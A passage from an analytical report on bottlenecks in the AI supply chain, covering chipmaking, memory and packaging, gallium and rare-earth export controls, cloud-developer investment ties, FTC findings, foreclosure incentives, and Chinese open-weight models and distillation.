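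TSMC in turn needs scanners from ASML, the only company that sells machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet light. Glass lenses absorb light of such a short wavelength, so the machines use mirrors instead. Manufacturers without these machines can partly make up for the lack by exposing the same layer several times with older scanners, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips.

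An AI processor also needs very fast memory. Generating each token requires moving a large part of the model's weights from memory to the processor, so with slow memory the processor spends much of its time waiting. The makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) stack memory chips so that the stack can sit right beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense wiring between them. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections.

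Processors are made largely of silicon, and gallium is used mostly in the equipment around them. Gallium compounds go into power converters, radar and some of the lasers that carry data between servers. Rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium go into strong magnets for wind turbines, electric vehicles and missiles. A mineral cut-off would therefore affect data centres mainly through their electrical and networking equipment, and would affect arms manufacturers more directly.

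A high concentration index does not show which input is in short supply at a given moment. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. If logic runs short, AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for the rest. Memory and packaging have almost no other buyers to outbid, so only new capacity can relieve a shortage. ASML's monopoly was complete throughout this period, but the tighter constraint was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory once TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity.

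### A higher price or no supply

Akimitsu argues that the danger from a concentrated input depends on its share of the product's cost. Suppose that the share is θ and that the input's price becomes k times what it was, while the manufacturer goes on using the same amount. Then

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 + θ(k − 1)

| Input's share of cost | Price doubles | Price rises tenfold | Supply stops, with no substitute |
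|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cost rises 1% | Cost rises 9% | Production stops |
| 14% | Cost rises 14% | Cost rises 126% | Production stops |
| 63% | Cost rises 63% | Cost rises 567% | Production stops |

If a product costs $1,000 to make and contains $10 of some metal, doubling the metal's price raises the cost to only $1,010, but the manufacturer can't make the product without the metal. According to Akimitsu, gallium is such a metal and makes up a negligible part of a finished chip's cost. World gallium output in 2025 was about 909 tonnes, which would be worth less than $1 billion even at an assumed price of $1,000 per kilogram. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing in just three quarters of that year was $111 billion, according to company accounts compiled by Epoch AI.

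Epoch AI estimated that memory grew from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic stayed at about 13 to 14 percent. A 5 percent rise in TSMC's wafer prices would therefore add only about 0.7 percent to the cost of components, while a doubling of memory prices would add 63 percent.

Expensive memory is a bigger problem for chip designers with thin profit margins than for Nvidia. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B200 processor costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If memory makes up 63 percent of the production cost, or about $4,000, a doubling of its price would raise that cost to about $10,400. Nvidia could absorb the increase and still earn a large margin. If it instead passed the $4,000 on to a customer paying $35,000, the price would rise by about 11 percent.

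The argument about lost supply is strongest when the loss is total. If half the world's gallium disappeared, chip and equipment makers could pay ten times the old price with little effect on their costs, and makers of cheaper products would have to stop buying it. Outbidding other buyers fails only when there is nothing left to buy, or when the seller refuses particular customers and can stop others from reselling to them.

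When an input is a small share of costs, protecting against a supply disruption is also cheap. A manufacturer with annual costs of $1 billion could stockpile a year's supply of an input that makes up 1 percent of those costs for $10 million. Buying all of that input from a second supplier at twice the usual price would add 1 percent to its total costs. A year's supply of memory, by contrast, would tie up most of a chip designer's component budget and might be out of date before anyone used it.

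Akimitsu argues that nobody has built a second supply because an established producer can cut its price until a newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, so buyers saved a little money but lost their alternative suppliers. A government can reduce the risk to a newcomer by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price. For gallium, this would cost very little compared with the value of the industries that need it.

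### Counting by company and by country

If ten developers each have 10 percent of the market, counting by company gives an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If five are American and five are Chinese, counting by country gives 2 × 50² = 5,000, although each developer's share is unchanged.

Real models are similarly more concentrated by country than by developer. Using a list of frontier models released each year, Akimitsu found an index of about 490 by developer in 2025. Of the 164 models listed for that year, 79 were Chinese and 68 were American, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040 by country. The country index was about 2,977 in 2023 and about 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. The list defines the frontier broadly enough to include 164 models in one year, and it gives a minor release the same weight as the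 best model in the world. Usage on OpenRouter is also concentrated by country, with about 66 percent going to Chinese models and 33 percent to American ones in July 2026.

Companies from the same country still compete for customers, so the country index is a poor guide to prices. It matters when a government can make all its companies act together. Having three American developers to choose from protects a German ministry if one goes bankrupt or behaves badly, but a single order from Washington could cut it off from all three. Akimitsu's gallium score matters for the same reason. Several Chinese companies may compete to sell the metal, but they all need Beijing's permission to export it.

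Memory looks more concentrated by country than by company too. The company index of 4,174 is consistent with shares of about 57, 22 and 21 percent, and two of the three suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Combining their shares gives a country index of roughly 6,600. But a company's factories may be outside its home country. A TSMC plant in Arizona counts as Taiwanese when assessing who controls the technology, but as American when assessing what would survive a blockade of Taiwan. Akimitsu notes that merger law is of little use for bottlenecks like these. An American regulator can block a merger between cloud companies, but it cannot create a second ASML or break up China's refining industry.

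### How a state uses a bottleneck

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of them can deny an adversary access, which they call the chokepoint effect, or learn about others by monitoring what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send payment messages. American officials obtained data from it to trace terrorist finance, and Western governments had it disconnect Iranian banks.

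An export licence can do both. An official who has to approve each shipment can refuse it, delay it or attach conditions, and the application tells the official who is buying and for what. China began to require licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. The following year it stopped selling either metal to the United States, and gallium became much more expensive in the rest of the world. In early December 2026 its main later controls stood as follows:

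| Control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports (goods with civilian and military uses) to US military users | 2024 | In force |
| Case-by-case licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, on processing equipment and on some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

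The suspensions began after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea in late 2025, and were due to end in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November Beijing added two months to the pause on rare-earth controls while it negotiated a longer trade deal with Washington. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced a similar extension for gallium two weeks later. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the timing of the gallium extension roughly matched the trade truce.

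Beijing presents these steps differently. In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a Chinese trade researcher called the gallium extension a sign of goodwill and said the controls serve national security and international stability. Even so, China could still be using the controls for bargaining. A threat is more useful in a negotiation if a government can withdraw and renew it, and a two-month suspension lets China do either.

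The controls that Beijing kept also suggest a narrower purpose. They cover American military users and, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out, the rare earths most important for high-performance magnets. The truce has therefore given American missile manufacturers much less relief than it has given makers of civilian electronics.

A ban on sales to one country can be evaded if traders elsewhere buy the metal and resell it there. This helps to explain China's October 2025 rules, which applied to some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied similar rules to semiconductors. Such rules intrude seriously on countries that have taken neither side, because a company in India, for example, could need permission from Beijing or Washington to sell to a company in Brazil.

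Gallium is a convenient source of leverage for China because China loses little revenue by withholding it, while the industries that buy it are worth hundreds of times that revenue. But each time China withholds gallium, buyers have a reason to find another source. Since the 2023 controls, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, and China's leverage will last roughly until those projects are complete.

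Taiwan would find it harder to use its position as leverage. Its government has authority over most of TSMC's factories and could restrict their exports, but it relies on American arms and political support, and many of TSMC's largest customers are American. TSMC also cannot expand or maintain its most advanced lines without Dutch machines and American equipment and software. Buyers have more reason to worry about a war, blockade or earthquake that stops production for everyone. China would suffer too, since its companies buy chips from Taiwan, but a government prepared to fight a war might accept the loss.

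The United States controls its own bottlenecks in chip design and design software, and Gertz and Kilcrease want it to make foreign access to American computing depend on alignment with US security interests. China and the United States can therefore each hurt the other, which gives both a motive to keep the truce. The Netherlands and South Korea also control products that both great powers need, which gives them bargaining power but exposes them to pressure from both sides over whom they supply.

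### New chip designers

Nvidia's position has weakened somewhat because its largest customers now design processors of their own. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares suppliers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor:

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
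| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These shares give an HHI of about 4,800. Akimitsu's table of chip suppliers has one firm at 86 percent, which alone would give an HHI of almost 7,400. The gap may come partly from chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres, which a count of sales to outside customers would miss. These in-house chips relieve the pressure on other buyers, because Google needs to order fewer processors from Nvidia when it makes its own. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Google also supplies TPUs through its cloud service to customers such as Anthropic. Nvidia can respond by investing in its customers as well as by improving its products.

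But most of these chips are made in the same factories. Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom completes the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon gets help with its Trainium chips from companies such as Marvell and Alchip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, TSMC makes the advanced logic in the processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If four designers of equal size replaced a single one, the index for chip design would fall from 10,000 to 2,500, but an interruption at TSMC would still stop all four. A customer that buys from both Nvidia and Google is therefore better protected against high prices than against a crisis in Taiwan.

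Huawei is the main exception. After US rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, it turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no extreme-ultraviolet scanners. Huawei has only a 3 percent share in the table, and chips made without these scanners are harder to produce. They are still worth having for China because Washington cannot block the supply. A US ally has less reason to pay for a weaker chip as long as it trusts its access to better ones.

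### New factories and refineries

Efforts to spread production have not yet reduced TSMC's share of sales. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts it at 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66 percent two years earlier. Samsung had 6.4 percent and SMIC 5 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, calculated without the small foundries, rose from about 4,500 to about 5,700 over the same period. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TrendForce's separate estimate of 72.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 73 percent.

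These are shares of revenue, so they partly reflect TSMC's higher prices. Its rivals are growing too, although Samsung's foundry revenue rose 6 percent in the third quarter, while the whole market grew 13 percent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have 44 percent of a wider market in 2026, which includes companies making chips to their own designs. That figure is misleading for AI processors because most of those companies could not make them.

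Intel and Samsung both had products from their 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This technical progress is the best evidence that TSMC may face serious competition. Intel's production lines for this generation are in Arizona, and Samsung's are in South Korea. However, the products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and success with small chips does not guarantee success with large AI chips, where a single defect wastes much more silicon. Counterpoint says that Samsung still has to improve its yield, the proportion of chips that work, to win orders for advanced chips.

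Intel also has to win customers. It was not among the ten largest foundries in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lapedus in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. Lapedus mentioned unconfirmed reports of orders from Apple and Nvidia, and expected Intel's foundry business to keep losing money for the foreseeable future. A government that values a second source for security reasons may have to help pay for it while it loses money.

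TSMC has also begun to manufacture abroad, and its first Arizona factory started volume production in late 2024. Such plants reduce the danger from a blockade of Taiwan but not the dependence on TSMC. They also need packaging and memory nearby, because an Arizona wafer sent to Taiwan for packaging is still exposed to events there. Packaging capacity is growing. Zeng reported that by March 2026 TSMC had raised its target for CoWoS packaging to 125,000 wafers a month and that some orders were spilling over to other companies. If those companies learn to do the work well, packaging could become less concentrated because TSMC cannot keep up with demand.

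Mineral supplies would be easier to diversify than their scores suggest, because most of the concentration is in refining, and other countries could build refineries. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the metal. It has 32 percent of graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. Producing gallium elsewhere would not require new mines, since it is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production if refineries installed the equipment to recover it.

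New supplies of rare earths will take longer. Opening a mine commonly takes a decade or more from discovery, and other countries also have to match processing skills that Chinese companies have built up over twenty years. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers recover less than 5 percent of old magnets. Manufacturers can use less, though. The US Department of Energy estimated that if prices doubled, the heavy rare earth content of certain magnets would fall by about 43 percent. Akimitsu recommends strategic stockpiles of rare earths and tungsten because new supply will come too late to help in a crisis over the next few years.

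## Investment ties between chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers

Few developers can pay for frontier computing out of what their customers pay them. Much of the rest comes from the companies that sell them chips and cloud services, and those companies have become part-owners of their own customers. Four deals show how the investments and the cloud contracts go together:

| Investor | Developer | Investment | What the developer agreed to buy |
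|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13 billion committed, for about 27% | A further $250 billion of Azure cloud services |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion | $30 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in ten years |
| Google | Anthropic | Up to $40 billion, for a reported 14% so far | $200 billion of Google Cloud services in five years |

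Game Industry Library (2026) takes Microsoft's stake in OpenAI from the company's accounts, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports the planned Azure purchases. The technology journalist Bort describes Microsoft's deal with Anthropic. Anthropic and Amazon announced the terms of their deal themselves. The Google row is less certain because it relies on Parameter, a financial news site. Liyanage (2026), in *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO*, adds that Anthropic must reach performance milestones to receive the full $40 billion.

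Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. Under terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud, though they still appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had contracts with AWS and Google Cloud, so the change partly reflected existing arrangements.

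Amazon has also invested in both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI about two months before its latest Anthropic deal, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Nvidia joined the same OpenAI funding round with $30 billion, and in November 2025 it had promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. The investor newsletter Augment Pulse lists the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix among the buyers of Anthropic shares in May 2026.

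OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers but share several large shareholders. An investor with stakes in both gains little when one takes business from the other, and loses if a price war lowers the profits of both. How much such an investor could discourage competition depends on the rights that come with its stakes. Amazon's and Google's early shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

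SpaceX has gone further and owns several layers outright. It has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, and DevOps.com reported in December that it had also bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build. But SpaceX also rents processors in its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The investment firm InterCapital values that contract at up to $45 billion and reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which leaves little time to find a replacement of that size.

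### Following the money through one deal

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic works like this:

1. Amazon pays $5 billion for a larger stake in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion later.
2. Anthropic promises to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, partly on Amazon's Trainium chips.
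3. Amazon orders the chips from manufacturers, installs them in its data centres and rents them to Anthropic. The manufacturers record a sale, and Amazon records equipment that loses value over several years.
4. Anthropic pays for the computing it uses, and Amazon reports those payments as cloud revenue.
5. If other investors later pay a higher price for Anthropic shares, Amazon raises the value of its own holding and reports the increase as a gain.

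Cloud companies can record large gains when their stakes in AI developers are revalued. Amazon reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing shares it already held, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's deal with Anthropic means that money also moves in a circle among three companies. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys the processors from Nvidia.

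Amazon's revenue from Anthropic is real in the sense that Amazon has to supply the computing. Amazon's own cash can also cover only $25 billion of the $100 billion in promised purchases. The first $5 billion would cover six months of purchases at an average of $10 billion a year. According to The Decoder, the soundness of such deals depends on whether AI revenue keeps pace with the spending. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google together average about $50 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in April was $30 billion. The payments may start low and rise, but Anthropic has still made commitments that require it to grow.

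Microsoft now also depends heavily on OpenAI. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 70 percent of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. Newsquawk warns that Microsoft is financing part of this revenue itself. That part must be shrinking, since Microsoft had paid OpenAI only $11.7 billion in all the years up to December 2025. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion of the revenue at the end of June, roughly an average quarter's sales to OpenAI, as Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. In the following quarter, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

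### What FTC staff found in the contracts

Much of what outsiders know about the terms of these partnerships comes from an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they removed names and details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which company a finding concerns. The documents run only to September 2024.

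The staff found that the cloud companies' influence varied. At least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first.

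The contracts also required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic's commitments at the time were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents from several companies treated the two as linked. One company reasoned that it risked little, because if its partner ran out of money it could rent the data centres to others or use them itself. That reasoning is sensible if one developer fails, but less so in a general slump in demand for AI, when other cloud companies would also be looking for tenants.

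Some cloud partners also saw developers' revenue figures and customer numbers, and some had access to their model designs and training methods. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. The FTC was concerned that a cloud company could use such knowledge to compete with its partner. Each additional company that holds a developer's training methods also gives foreign spies another place to steal them from.

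### When a supplier worsens a rival's service

Foreclosure occurs when a supplier denies a rival an input or worsens the terms on which the rival gets it. The supplier can worsen the terms without changing the price, by slowing the service, tightening usage limits or delaying access to new features.

Suppose a developer earns $30 for each customer of an independent coding tool that runs on its model, and $60 for each customer of its own coding tool. If it slows the independent tool and 100 customers leave, it loses $3,000. It makes a net gain only if more than 50 of those customers switch to its own tool.

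Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. A single developer supplies a number of identical independent applications and also sells an application of its own. Customers choose by logit demand, a standard formula in which an application's market share rises smoothly with its quality and falls with its price. The developer sets the quality of service for each application, and gives its own a better service when

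α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the underlying model (α), the profit margin (m) and market share (s₀) of the developer's own application, and the market share of each rival (s). The right side is the income the developer gives up when rivals leave. It depends on the price rivals pay for access (p), the probability that a rival is active (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service rivals get (η), and the current level of that quality (q).

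The result fails when the right side is at least as large as the left, for example if access fees are high or if rivals leave readily when service gets worse. It depends heavily on Besanson's assumption of a single supplier, because an application maker that can send its requests to another developer's model will leave quickly if service gets worse. Software that switches between models is now common. Besanson acknowledges this limitation and leaves the case of several competing suppliers to later work.

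Besanson also tries to measure the danger company by company, but those figures deserve little weight. Google's reported service gap is 0.27, on a scale where service quality runs from 0 to 1. The gap is the left side of the formula minus the right. With Besanson's published values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and a cost parameter of 1), the left side cannot exceed 0.16 whatever the market shares are, so the gap cannot reach 0.27.

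About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and other users of its programming interface, so it has little reason to degrade that service to favour its consumer chatbot. The incentive is less clear in coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's own models. Besanson found no public evidence of unfair treatment as of April 2026, but such evidence would be hard to recognise. When developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing capacity elsewhere, but outsiders could not have distinguished such a move from an ordinary capacity shortage. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a company's own application and its public programming interface over several months and comparing the answers.

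Besanson listed Cursor among the tools running on Anthropic's models. SpaceX now owns Cursor and rents computing power to Anthropic, so each company may be able to harm the other. Fear of retaliation could restrain both, and a model in which only the supplier has power omits this effect.

The same incentives apply between cloud companies and developers. Google builds its own models and could gain by giving Anthropic poor service, but doing so would risk a huge cloud contract, and Google would bear 14 cents of every dollar that Anthropic's shareholders lost. A developer with no cloud company among its owners lacks that protection. FTC staff identified this as an area to watch because a cloud company might limit the computing it offers to its partner's competitors.

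### Too important to fail or to punish

Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a monopoly could become too big to fail. Investment ties could make several companies too big to fail even if none of them dominates its market. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, Microsoft would lose its largest AI customer and much of the value of its stake. As of June 2026, Microsoft had also signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, with terms of up to 20 years. It would have to find other uses for the part of that capacity planned for OpenAI. Nvidia and Amazon would lose money too. Officials might then feel obliged to rescue a developer to protect its suppliers.

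Microsoft could survive the loss of OpenAI's payments. Its operating income in the year to June was $155.2 billion, more than six times what it received from OpenAI. Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave have fewer other businesses to fall back on, so a chain of failures would be more likely to start with them.

A developer's models would survive its bankruptcy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people and computing power to continue the work. Microsoft's licence should let it keep existing products running, although it would have to recruit researchers to develop new ones. A government could therefore let shareholders lose their money but preserve the service, much as regulators close a failed bank while protecting its depositors.

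Governments find it harder to discipline an AI developer when many products rely on its models. Suspending an unsafe model would also interrupt those products, and the more damage a suspension would do, the less believable the threat of one becomes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, has more than 30 million paid seats, according to Microsoft (2026). Using two developers reduces the risk, because Microsoft could move at least some work from one to the other. Allied governments would share the damage from a failure or a suspension but have less control than the US government, because an American court or agency would probably decide what happened to the company.

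### One fault, many users

Shared suppliers also mean that one fault can interrupt many services at once. On 20 October 2025 a failure at AWS data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and applications around the world. The AI search service Perplexity went down, and the failure also affected Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website. Amazon attributed the failure to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the directory that tells computers where to find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but the resulting failures elsewhere took most of the day to clear.

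A second supplier can be a much weaker backup than it appears if it shares a cloud with the first. Suppose that two developers' services are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each developer's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both will be down at once for about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. A ministry that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic could be in this position if both serve it from AWS. The shared cloud would also be an attractive target for a hostile state, since one successful attack would disable both services.

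Anthropic spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and OpenAI can now do something similar. Using several providers protects a developer only if the others have spare capacity when one fails. The Decoder reports that Anthropic can barely keep up with demand, so losing a large cloud would probably force it to ration service. A government that cannot tolerate rationing would need a contract that gives it priority, and it could ask each supplier which data centres handle its requests.

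### The case for the partnerships

Without these partnerships, there might be fewer frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Google, had no older business to pay for their models. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the two developers large amounts of computing, sometimes at much larger discounts than cloud companies advertise. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The cloud companies also already had business customers, and more than 100,000 of these customers now run Anthropic's models on AWS.

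Anthropic's growth is good evidence for this view. Besanson cites figures that put Anthropic's share of business use of language models at 32 percent, up from about 12 percent in 2023, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI and 20 percent for Google. If Google tried to use its position as a supplier and part-owner to hold Anthropic back, it had little success. The loosening of OpenAI's contract also suggests that a successful developer can negotiate its way out of an exclusive arrangement.

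Anthropic's success shows that a developer with cloud partners can enter the market, but it is weak evidence about the chances of a newcomer without them. Inflection, Adept and Character.ai gave up independent development even though they had raised large sums. Partnerships may have increased the number of frontier developers from one or two to three or four while making it harder for any others to enter.

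### Competition authorities and the limits of merger law

The FTC voted to publish the staff study in the last days of the Biden administration. Lina Khan, then the chair, warned in an FTC press release that the partnerships it examined could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of computing and talent. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chair days later, dissented in part (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs still expected closer scrutiny of the industry under President Trump, because the Republican commissioners also favoured tougher enforcement against large technology companies.

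European authorities examined several of the partnerships as possible mergers and blocked none. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its merger powers. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it. The European Commission decided in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

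These decisions concerned much smaller deals than today's. When the CMA cleared Google's investment in Anthropic, the reported total was about $2.6 billion. A new review might still end the same way, because merger law deals mainly with who controls a company, and a minority stake combined with a huge cloud contract can create deep dependence without control. Besanson instead recommends rules on conduct, such as a duty to give outside customers the same quality of service as the supplier's own products. An authority could enforce such a duty without first proving that one company had taken over another.

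Neither approach deals with common failures, but EU financial law comes closer. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and inspect how they manage risk. In November 2025 they designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The act protects banks, insurers and other financial firms, so a defence ministry that uses the same data centres has to negotiate its own safeguards.

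## Chinese open-weight models and the spread of capability

Investors who put tens of billions of dollars into a frontier developer can recover their money only if its models stay ahead of cheaper substitutes for long enough. Chinese companies have been giving such substitutes away since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a laboratory backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

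Other Chinese developers followed, among them Alibaba with its Qwen models, Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) with GLM, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot with Kimi. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026) in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. When the model launched, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, against 58 for Opus. No open-weight model had previously come so close to the best closed models on that index.

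### How followers catch up

A follower saves money because it already knows what works. The leader pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful one, and much of what it learns soon becomes public.

DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and any laboratory can copy the three that Grogan (2026) picks out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. They come from the technical report on V3, the base model for R1. First, V3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parts of which only a few work on any one token, so each token passes through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5 percent. Second, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. Third, it trained V3 on about 22 tokens of text per parameter, close to the ratio of 20 that earlier research had recommended as the best use of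 a fixed amount of computing.

The best-known figure about DeepSeek, a training cost of under $6 million, covers only the final training run of V3. It leaves out earlier research, staff and the purchase of the chips. Grogan instead gives it as the cost of R1 and compares it with the $5 billion to $10 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected for frontier training runs in 2025 and 2026.

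Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch marks its computing estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but even needing a fifth as much computing would let a company follow the frontier on a much smaller budget.

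A follower can skip the expensive early stages of training by downloading another company's open-weight model and training it further. Moonshot trained its own model further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new version has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent to 8.3 percent.

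Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a follower some of what a closed developer has not published. A full worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model much more than the same length of ordinary web text. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to resemble a busy programmer's ordinary use.

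The three companies also collected relatively little text. If their 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, the total was 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on almost 15 trillion, about 900 times as many. Anthropic may have missed other accounts, and its count excludes what the companies took from other developers. Still, distillation on this scale looks like a supplement to the later stages of training, where a few good examples can have a large effect, rather than a replacement for the rest. Even the White House, which wants to stop the practice, says that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

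### How far behind?

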